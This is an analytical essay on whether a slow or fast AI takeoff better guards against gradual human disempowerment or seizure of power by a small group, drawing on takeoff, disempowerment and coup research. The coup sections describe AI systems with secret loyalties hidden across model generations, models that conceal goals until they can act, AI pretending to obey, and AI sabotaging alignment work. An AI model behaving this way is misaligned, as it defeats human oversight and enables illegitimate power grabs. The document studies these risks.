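# Choosing the Pace of the Transition to Advanced AI: Gradual Disempowerment Against Power Concentration

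## What it means to choose a pace, and the argument that the two risks pull apart

The transition to advanced AI, which many writers call the takeoff, is the period between AI that matches skilled people at most work and AI that far exceeds them. Its pace is how much calendar time it takes. Some researchers fear that a slow transition would let people gradually lose influence over their own societies. Others fear that a fast one would let a single person, company or government take control. If both groups are right, slowing the transition makes such a takeover less likely but a gradual loss of influence more likely.

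Writers disagree about what counts as slow. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord define a slow takeoff as one lasting years or decades and a fast one as lasting months, weeks or days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for decades to centuries and "fast" for minutes to days. A two-year transition is therefore moderate on Bostrom's scale but slow on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's. Their scale suits a question about companies and governments, whose budget and election cycles are measured in years.

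### Start, length and smoothness

Pace is easy to confuse with the transition's start date and with its smoothness, meaning how evenly capability rises.

Forecasters usually argue about when advanced AI will arrive. The answer depends partly on the definition. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But an early date does not imply a short transition. Sarma and colleagues think *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with a very early start, may still be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

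A transition's smoothness is also separate from its length. Even a ten-year transition could include a sudden jump, and progress could be steady throughout a six-month one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. This definition concerns smoothness as much as length, because it depends on whether strong but manageable growth comes before explosive growth. A sudden jump removes the warning that people would otherwise react to, however long the whole transition lasts.

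How long it lasts depends a good deal on whether AI can speed up the research that improves AI. A strong enough effect would produce an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid growth in capability that AI's own research drives. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong is strong enough. Their condition for progress that accelerates without any additional people or chips is a product:

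return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, at about 1. They put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. The remaining quantity, the response of research productivity to capability, must then exceed 1/6.5, or roughly 0.15. A model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

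Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per index point. They spread a fourfold speed-up, which Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey, over the 16 points between a model of February 2025 and one of 2026. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average may be lower. They also think the gain per point has been rising, and an average over the whole period would hide a late rise. On these numbers a fast transition had not begun, though Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out one starting soon.

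### Pace as a choice

Pace became a live policy choice in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, to slow the improvement of their models without halting it. His reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed writing speed limits into law, and Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks.

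Companies and governments influence the pace only indirectly, through narrower decisions about training runs, chips or the use of new models. These decisions can postpone the transition, lengthen it, or both. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a rule that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research. If the rule covered every improvement from January 2027, the group's model suggests it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The period between those two milestones would then start about two months later and last roughly one and a half to three months longer, though subtracting one median from another is a crude way to estimate the increase. By contrast,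 the group estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, because other research would continue.

Choosing a pace also means deciding who sets it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more critical. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Because one of the dangers is too much power in too few hands, deciding who sets the pace is part of the problem.

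### The dangers on each side

Gradual disempowerment is the unplanned loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that societal systems serve people largely because they need people's work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the closely related "gradual loss of control" as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one.

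In a seizure of power, a small group deliberately and illegitimately takes control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied the danger of AI-enabled coups, in which AI makes such a seizure possible. The clearest difference from gradual disempowerment is that somebody has to want a seizure of power and act on it.

Power concentration is an outcome in which a very small number of people hold most power, however they came by it. At the extreme, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or one person. A coup would produce this outcome, but ordinary commerce might too, and power is already partly concentrated. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that the three richest men together hold over $1 trillion and that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair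 elections.

Pace also affects a third risk, that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended, might itself take control. This complicates any simple trade-off between the other two risks. Most writers on this danger want more time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect that in a slow takeoff researchers would know much better what kind of system they faced, and that public concern could multiply safety work, perhaps by hundreds of times. Writers disagree about how much time would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years.

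### The argument in four premises

The argument that the two risks pull apart uses three terms. A transition is multipolar when it involves several actors of comparable power, and unipolar when one actor dominates. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next.

1. A slow transition keeps several actors near the frontier.
2. Long competition among many actors erodes human influence.
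3. A fast transition leaves one actor far ahead of the others, or lets it advance unobserved.
4. An actor in that position can seize control.

So someone who worries mainly about gradual disempowerment has a reason to prefer a fast transition, while someone who worries mainly about a seizure of power has a reason to prefer a slow one.

Few authors state the whole argument. Its parts come from separate literatures on takeoff speeds, disempowerment and coups. The takeoff writing is older, and much of it concerns misaligned AI. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, for example, assert something close to premise 1 and conclude that people should generally push towards slow takeoffs. They say it is unclear whether multipolar outcomes are good overall, but count it as an advantage that such outcomes would probably preserve something like the existing balance of power in the short term. They do not discuss the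 erosion that premise 2 describes.

The claim that a slow transition would have many actors depends on competitors being able to catch up with the leader. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reason that a commercial developer would probably license copies of its system, and that competitors would have time to develop alternatives. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* retracts an earlier argument that a single project could keep a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, through a slow takeoff. If progress speeds up tenfold, a project that stays three calendar years ahead has a lead equal to thirty years of progress at the old rate. If the project makes only a small fraction of the world's progress itself, staying three years ahead is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

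That reasoning also shows how premise 1 could fail. A leader that kept its best models to itself and made most of the progress alone would not have to share the gains. It might buy its rivals or control the chips they need. A government could bar all but one company from the field and then slow that company down.

Premise 3 also depends on leads, and speed might matter because the same lead covers a larger share of a shorter transition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A three-month lead is one fortieth of a ten-year transition but half of a six-month one, so in the faster transition the leader finishes when its nearest rival is only halfway through. Cunningham and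 colleagues likewise argue that even a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power over the world.

The calculation assumes that the lead stays at three months, but the argument about catching up gives reason to doubt this. If rivals use the same published ideas and have comparable stocks of chips, their lag may shrink as progress speeds up, and a fast transition could be fast for several actors. If instead the leader's progress comes mainly from its own AI researchers, the lead could grow, possibly in a slow transition too. Much of the dispute over premises 1 and 3 therefore depends on where a leader's progress comes from.

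Another version of premise 3 doesn't require a large lead. Sarma and colleagues describe a feedback loop that runs inside a laboratory before its products reach the economy, so outsiders see little of it until late. This version fails if outsiders can see what is happening inside the companies, for instance through independent evaluators who work there with the same access as employees.

An actor that is far ahead still has to turn its advantage into control, which is the subject of premise 4. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways to do this. A dictator could build a police force and an army of drones and robots that follow every order. A company or country at the frontier could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulation to make a temporary advantage permanent. Cunningham and colleagues add that rapid change might briefly increase the power of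 political elites, who could use it to capture institutions.

The premise would be false if such an advantage ran out before its holder could use it. Robots need factories, and other states could resist with armies and nuclear weapons. An AI system might also refuse to take part if its developers had trained it to. There is some historical support for doubting the premise. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions the balance between great powers shifted towards the country that spread a technology through its economy, regardless of which country pioneered it. People disagree about whether that pattern would hold for AI that can help with its own adoption.

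This leaves premise 2, the claim about erosion. It builds on Kulveit and colleagues' argument that companies and states that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that do not, and adds that a longer contest does more damage. That addition would be wrong if the damage depended on how capable AI becomes and how widely people adopt it. A slower transition would then spread the same loss over more years, and perhaps reduce it if people used the time to build protections. In *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one contributor can imagine AI going the way of nuclear power, with everyone taking extensive safety measures for granted, but finds it more plausible that gradual adoption would lead people to dismiss concerns as alarmist.

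Erosion might also stop itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while AI disrupts society. If the disruption damaged the economies and states that pay for AI development, progress could stall before people had lost much influence. That would count against premise 2, though the damage would itself be harmful.

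Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish the conclusion on their own. In the argument, rival actors make a coup harder by checking one another, but they also displace people by competing. If courts, armies and legislatures can provide the checks, or an agreement can restrain the competition, then the number of actors near the frontier matters less, and reducing one risk need not increase the other. The premises also don't establish how large either risk is, or that it changes steadily with pace. A three-year transition might be too short for much erosion of human influence and too long for a runaway lead, or it might allow both.

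## Gradual disempowerment and whether a longer transition makes it worse

Premise 2, that long competition erodes human influence, goes further than the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues. Someone could accept that competition erodes human influence and still doubt that the pace of the transition makes much difference.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, governments and cultures broadly produce what people want, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which protects people even when nobody is trying to. A government that lets its population sicken or emigrate loses taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants. This protection is easy to overlook because every society has always had it.

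AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes the need for people to do it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its summary of Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power this way without anyone intending harm. A financial firm's AI traders beat human traders, and a politician with AI advisers wins an election. Neither the firm nor the politician feels any loss of power, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Meanwhile, the AI pursues measures of success that only roughly match what is good for people, and the mismatch shows up late.

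In the economy, people lose their wages and then their say in what companies produce. In culture, AI comes to make most of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture that stopped its members from working or staying alive would die out with them, but once machines do the work, a society could adopt beliefs that harm its own members and still grow rich. Tom Davidson, who also studies AI-enabled coups, calls this part of the cultural argument a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the state, a bureaucracy might run efficiently on AI and leave citizens no real way to change what it does.

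Each of these areas could in principle restrain the others. Voters could demand laws that keep people in work, and consumers could boycott companies that replace their workers. But as one restraint weakens, the others become harder to use. A company that grows rich by replacing people can use the money to lobby and advertise against laws that protect jobs, and a state with powerful AI can influence what its citizens believe.

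The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, stresses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't require AI systems to disobey, misunderstand their instructions or conspire. Jan Kulveit, in a reply to Davidson, adds that he expects an institution's AI to serve the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally in charge. Davidson is less convinced, and thinks the most plausible versions of the scenario depend on misaligned AI or end in power concentration.

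People can also lose influence without losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of recovering their influence. Dependence on AI does not have to lead to permanent disempowerment. By this definition, a society that depends heavily on AI for ten years but can still change course is better off than one that loses that ability in ten months.

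### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a state collects $100 billion a year, with $75 billion from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy, and $25 billion from taxes on company profits. If a tenth of the workforce stopped work for a year, the lost taxes alone would cut the state's revenue by 7.5%. If companies that earn a tenth of the profits moved abroad, revenue would fall by 2.5%.

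Suppose AI then takes over most work and revenue doubles to $200 billion, with $20 billion coming from wages and $180 billion from the profits of companies that run AI. The same strike now costs the state 1% of its revenue, while the same departure of companies costs it 9%.

This state is twice as rich and could treat its citizens better, but it has less to lose by neglecting them. Spending on schools used to raise wages and therefore tax revenue, but a data centre now brings a better return. Companies can threaten to leave unless the government repeals a rule that reserves certain jobs for people. If it repeals the rule, more people lose their jobs, wages supply even less of its revenue, and the next threat is harder to resist. Ministers still face elections, but they can also use AI to persuade or monitor the voters they have disappointed.

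Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters so much. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. They could still vote. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. A general strike today stops trains and hospitals, which frightens a government more than the lost revenue does. It would be much less frightening if AI ran the trains and most of the hospitals.

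Davidson also objects that people can lose their wages without losing their income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, the state can tax those at more than 50% and distribute the proceeds. Kulveit replies that people would then rely much more on the state to enforce property rights and collect taxes. He points out that Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the monarch's name, though the monarch no longer has much say in how it is spent. Davidson answers that income already depends completely on the state. That is true, but today's state also depends on its workers, and in the example their share of its revenue has fallen from 75% to 10%.

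### Damage that builds up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to catastrophe, which ends very differently from gradual disempowerment. In what she calls accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. She compares the build-up of harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together can change the climate for good.

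Her method comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part, such as a small trading error, spreads to others, and feedback enlarges it. For example, more surveillance provokes resistance, and the government responds with more surveillance. Beyond a critical threshold, even a modest shock can transform the whole system. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

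Institutions break down in this scenario, whereas those that Kulveit and colleagues describe keep working efficiently but no longer for people's benefit. This affects how soon people would react, because a power cut is easier to notice than a well-run service that nobody can influence any more.

In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, companies adopted AI so quickly that workers had no time to move into other jobs, so the speed of adoption caused part of the harm. Her sketch shows risk accumulating in an upward zigzag, with partial recoveries between setbacks. A longer transition would give society more time to recover from each setback if it spread the same setbacks over more years, but it might leave society weaker if the extra years brought extra setbacks. Her account leaves both possibilities open because the sketch's time axis has no units.

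### What a longer contest could add

Competition works by repeated selection, and a slow transition allows more rounds of it. Suppose two insurers use the same AI, but one has an employee approve every claim. The fully automated insurer pays claims sooner and charges less, so it gains customers, and the next company to enter the market copies it. Companies set budgets every year and most democracies hold national elections every few years, so a ten-year transition contains many such rounds, while a six-month one contains hardly any.

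Dependence may also grow with use. Employees who no longer do a task forget how to do it, and new recruits never learn. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences is a critic of gradual scenarios, but parts of his *Why do we need social singularity?* support this point. He describes how choices, such as railway gauges, become hard to reverse once organisations have spent money on them and built routines around them. He also imagines that people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies could form a powerful bloc in favour of further expansion. Such a bloc would presumably be larger after ten years than after one.

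The length of the transition affects culture directly, because children grow up at the same speed however fast AI improves. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became strongly attached within days to robots that could not speak, and used them as a source of security while separated from their mothers. The experiment did not address whether such children would later be content to let AI govern them. But a twenty-year transition, unlike one lasting a few months, would produce adults who had known AI companions all their lives.

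Gradual losses are also hard to notice. People can resist a coup because it happens on a particular day, but a commander who accepts an AI system's recommendations slightly more often each year has no such moment to react to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle reductions in human control may escape detection until people have already given up their authority. It also lists research questions from Kulveit and colleagues, including where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Until researchers find those thresholds, people in a slow transition will have more chances to stop in time but won't know when they need to.

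### Could people respond in time?

Davidson, by contrast, thinks the slowness of gradual disempowerment makes it easier to counter. He argues that people could study it as it unfolded and, with help from powerful AI, respond much more effectively than they could today, whereas it may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup by the time it is apparent.

He also doubts that AI would stay as the most distinctive version of the story requires, serving people badly enough to cause drift but not so badly that it seeks power. During the years of drift, developers could use millions of AI systems to reduce misalignment. Systems aligned well enough to do this honestly would probably correct the remaining flaw, while any that sabotaged the work would pose the ordinary danger of AI takeover. Like the point about responding to visible harms, this argument favours a slow transition because it assumes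 that people have years to fix the problem.

Davidson then makes the strongest case he can against his own view. In his scenario, about twenty frontier companies and several geopolitical blocs compete. People come to think it acceptable for AI to spend resources on its own preferences, and companies stop offering truthful AI on subjects that make them look bad. A minority sees the danger, but the rest treat its warnings as attacks on their status. Rival states can't verify one another's AI, so they can't agree to stop. To keep up, people have to use AI systems that return a tiny amount of value and divert more than 99% to whatever the AI wants. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected. He still thinks cultural change on that scale is unlikely, partly because radical change often comes when an older generation dies, and he expects people to live much longer.

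A society can notice a harm and still fail to stop it. Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change is awkward for Davidson, since governments have known about global warming for decades and have not stopped it. Mowshowitz thinks that limiting the use of AI would be far harder than pausing its development, because people, companies and countries would all be competing, and AI would give each of them a better way to get things done. If he is right, a society could see its influence shrink each year and still not agree on a remedy.

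Jedlička objects that people in the gradual scenarios hardly react. He finds that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that increases the harm but none that limits it. Yet workers have often fought the machines that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters broke threshing machines during the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI, and activists have tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

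He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's employment protections might soften the effects of job losses, and China's government can control both the use of AI and what the public hears about it. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment that is global and permanent, which is harder to bring about if some countries adopt AI late or under strict conditions. But competition could still reduce those differences if the cautious countries fell behind economically or militarily.

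History gives only limited reason to expect resistance to succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Jedlička also notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to stop any revolution. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while people still had something to withhold. A slow transition would give them longer to organise, provided they saw the danger soon enough. Jedlička allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

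Kulveit's remark about the British monarchy prompted a similar dispute in the comments on Davidson's essay. One reader objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and subtly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and their successors gave way peacefully because they had seen what could happen if they refused. On this reading, AI would have to take some countries by force before others surrendered quietly. But the example also counts against relying on awareness, because Charles and James lost even though both knew they were losing power and had armies.

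### Unreliable AI and the rebuilding of work

Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, regards slow, hard-to-reverse handovers as the most plausible existential risk from AI, because AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 41% chance of succeeding on all four. On a test of real tax work that he cites, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but only 29% of the time on five attempts in a row. A takeover would require this kind of consistent success, since AI systems might have to run a criminal enterprise undetected for months or keep officials' confidence through repeated setbacks.

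Organisations have responded to agents' unreliability by limiting what agents do alone, which keeps people involved for now. Skorburg reports that Pan and colleagues interviewed and surveyed more than a hundred people who build agents. Of the deployed agents they could measure, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and three quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to check the work.

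Skorburg does not expect this to last. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, first made its cars reliable in a restricted part of suburban Phoenix with new roads and sunny weather, then improved them with data gathered on the road. He thinks most routes to reliable AI will similarly involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do. A hospital might redesign its records and procedures so that an AI system rarely meets a case it can't handle. Each change could be sensible on its own and expensive to undo. So the unreliability that guards against sudden takeover also gives organisations a reason to reorganise around AI, which adds to the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes.

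This argument partly supports premise 2, because rebuilding takes time and AI that quickly became reliable would require less rebuilding. But a hospital that redesigns its procedures can also decide which decisions its doctors keep. Unreliability might also simply delay automation. Nathan Witkin, whose *AI's Reliability Gap* Skorburg draws on, expects unreliability to hold back AI's transformative effects well into the future. If he is right, it would presumably hold back the replacement of people too.

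The first step in the mechanism, in which employers come to need people less, may be visible in the hiring of young people. Hiring figures would show whether employers were taking on fewer beginners for work that AI can do. It would be harder to establish that AI was the cause, because a weak economy can also cut hiring. Comparing these jobs with ones that AI can't yet do would help, since a general slump would reduce hiring in both.

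Hiring figures don't measure influence, which people may keep if they find other work or live on income from property. The figures also cover only a few years, during which AI steadily improved, so they can't separate the effect of better AI from the effect of having had AI for longer.

### Capability, adoption and elapsed time

Whether pace matters depends on exactly that separation. A simplified sum makes the difference explicit. Rate human influence at 100 points when the transition begins, and suppose that by the end of it people have lost

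effect of more capable AI + (yearly erosion − yearly repair) × years

The first term is the influence people lose because AI can do their work, no matter how long AI took to learn to do it. Yearly erosion is the influence they would lose each year to competition, habit and dependence even if AI stopped improving. Yearly repair is the influence they win back each year, for example through new laws.

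Suppose that people lose 40 points to more capable AI, and that each year erosion takes another 3 and repair restores 1. They then lose 44 points in total over a two-year transition and 60 over a ten-year one, so the longer transition is worse, as premise 2 implies. If erosion takes 1 point a year and repair restores 3, the total losses are 36 and 20, and the slower transition is much better. These invented figures illustrate a real disagreement. Davidson's argument implies that repair would usually be strong, while Mowshowitz knows of no good way to bring it about.

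Counting losses only until the transition ends also makes the fast transition look better than it is. With the first set of figures, a society that finished its transition in two years and kept competing for another eight would have lost 60 points by year ten, the same as the slow society. The loss would probably be larger, because people would spend those eight years competing with AI far beyond their own abilities. The fast society loses less only if something stops the erosion soon after the transition ends.

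Mowshowitz points out that gradual disempowerment is gradual compared with a sudden takeover, and may still take only a few years. He cites Benjamin Todd's suggestion of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could easily come sooner. He also quotes the researcher known as davidad, who in early 2025 forecast an irrecoverable loss of control in one to five years and human extinction in ten to twenty. If estimates like these are right, even a two-year transition might be long enough for humans to lose control irrecoverably, and people might not feel the worst effects until years later.

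A faster transition could increase the first term too. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that adjustment costs rise with the speed of technological change, as some economists argue they did when Chinese imports disrupted labour markets. They also warn that regulators, legal systems and democratic procedures might lag behind. For example, if a parliament needs two years to pass a law, it can't do much about a transition that lasts one year.

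Capability and adoption may not move together, though everything above assumes they do. Sarma and colleagues note that capability could advance quickly while the wider economy changes slowly, or that modest improvements could spread quickly and transform the economy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a firm's decision to adopt a technology from its spread through society, which may require changes to laws, norms and the structure of organisations. It describes that spread as slow in areas where safety is critical. People lose influence when organisations hand over work and decisions to AI, and a better model in a laboratory does not by itself cause that. A rule that slowed only the training of new models could therefore give companies several more years to build existing ones into everything they do. A rule that also slowed the use of existing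 models in courts, ministries and armies would be less likely to have this effect.

A longer transition erodes human influence more if competition displaces people faster than new laws and institutions restore their influence, even while AI improves slowly. For the longer transition to be worse overall, the losses must also be hard to reverse, and the faster transition must lead to a world in which the erosion stops. AI that helped people rebuild their institutions might stop it, but it could do so in a slower transition too. A faster transition could also end the competition early, and the most direct way for that to happen is for one company or government to win.

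## Seizure of power by a small group and what speed adds

A company that won the race to advanced AI would still face a government with an army, and a government that won would still face courts, elections and its own officials. According to Premise 4, an actor far enough ahead could overcome these obstacles. Such obstacles have often prevented takeovers because anyone who wants to take over a country needs many people to help, or at least to stand aside.

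### Why coups have needed many people

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government abruptly. In an executive coup, a head of state dismantles the checks on his power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists, and there may be no clear date on which the old legal order ended.

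A military coup depends on what soldiers expect of one another, an argument Davidson draws from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they support whoever they think will win, and they judge this by what the others seem to be doing. A minority of an army can therefore take power if the majority wrongly believes that everyone else has already accepted the new regime. In a stable democracy, the same reasoning works against the plotters. American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a president who wanted their help with a coup would get very little.

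A new ruler also needs cooperation after taking power. Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. Leaders of executive coups depend on supporters from the beginning, so they have to offer a cause that ministers, officials and voters can believe in. This limits how openly they can grab power.

A government's need for people's work protects against coups, as it does against the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. AI that could replace soldiers and civil servants would weaken both protections, whether or not anyone intended to exploit this.

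### How AI could remove the need

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in detail in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development, and that can also do physical work through robots. They estimate that an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. They describe three risk factors.

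One route to a seizure of power is singular loyalty, in which an institution's AI staff obey a single leader. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and a leader has to keep earning their support. AI systems could do none of these things and obey a leader who hasn't earned their support. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect AI to be so obedient by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow the law, above all in armies and governments. But they describe how it might happen anyway if a state, during a confrontation with a rival power, hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which should prevail when the two conflict. In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

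AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve their employer or the public while advancing the interests of a small group. The paper argues that leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger here. Once AI does most of the work of building new AI, an executive could arrange for each generation of systems to pass a hidden loyalty to the next without any employee knowing. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Testing might catch a secret loyalty before an army bought the system, but this would be difficult if the developer's technology were far ahead of the testers'.

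The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Executives or officials might keep the best systems to themselves and cite security or productivity as the reason. A few people would then have better strategic advice and more research capacity than everyone who might oppose them. Exclusive access also makes the other two risk factors worse, since a group with the best AI could hide a loyalty more effectively or work out which institutions' systems would support it.

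This argument is about what future systems would make possible, so no past coup can confirm it. But much of it doesn't depend on the details of the forecast. The authors think a single dominant project would make the risk significantly higher, but they expect a serious risk even with several companies at the frontier, because each company has its own executives and each government has its own head. They also don't assume that AI does what its developers want. A leader might attempt a coup with AI that was only pretending to obey, and then lose power to it.

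The most questionable step is replacing people, because human soldiers in an army that was half robots could still refuse orders. Singh's account suggests that these soldiers would protect a country less than it seems. If a coup can succeed with a small part of the army while the rest hesitate, a would-be ruler needs only some obedient machines and enough confusion among everyone else.

Pace affects these risk factors in opposite directions. A fast transition favours exclusive access, because a group can get it inside one laboratory before anyone else has adopted the laboratory's technology. Singular and secret loyalties become dangerous mainly once AI is doing jobs in ministries and armies. Putting it there requires procurement, testing and political approval, and a slow transition leaves more time for all three.

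### What a lead is worth at different speeds

Premise 3 says that a fast transition leaves one actor far ahead. The simplest argument for it is arithmetical. If capability doubles at a steady interval, the ratio between the leader's capability and its nearest rival's is

capability gap = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of twelve months, a three-month lead puts the leader 19% ahead, because 2^(3/12) is about 1.19. The table applies the same formula to shorter doubling times. Its last column shows how short the lead would have to become for the leader to stay only 19% ahead.

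| Capability doubles every | Gap from a three-month lead | Lead that keeps the gap at 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 3 months |
| 3.6 months | 1.78 | 27 days |
| half a month | 64 | 4 days |

The half-month figure is invented to represent an intelligence explosion. The 3.6-month figure comes from the evaluation organisation METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports how quickly the length of the tasks that AI can complete is growing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and a model counts as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The tasks are largely software work, so the figure only illustrates what a fairly fast doubling would imply.

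Equal ratios of task length also don't represent equal differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A ratio of 64 could therefore represent a huge difference in ability or a more modest one, depending on the task lengths being compared.

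The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less when comparing a leader with its rival, since the error would shift both in the same direction.

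A bigger uncertainty is whether the lead stays at three months. If it shrank in proportion to the doubling time, as in the table's last column, the extra speed would not widen the gap.

The case for premise 1 relies on the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's retraction of an earlier argument. In the model in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, projects discover new ideas faster the more ideas they already have. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader and its rival are like two identical cars accelerating on to a motorway, one starting three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The table's middle column shows the same pattern, with a constant lead and a rapidly growing gap.

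Now suppose 90% of the leader's new ideas come from discoveries that everyone can use. Kokotajlo compares this to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot, and the result is much closer to the table's last column. Extra speed therefore helps a leader most when it keeps its discoveries secret.

One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that secrecy might get easier because leaks and spying depend on people, who don't speed up when research does. A company could therefore accumulate many more ideas before the next leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would make dominance more likely than in earlier periods of rapid progress, but he was unsure whether it would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink.

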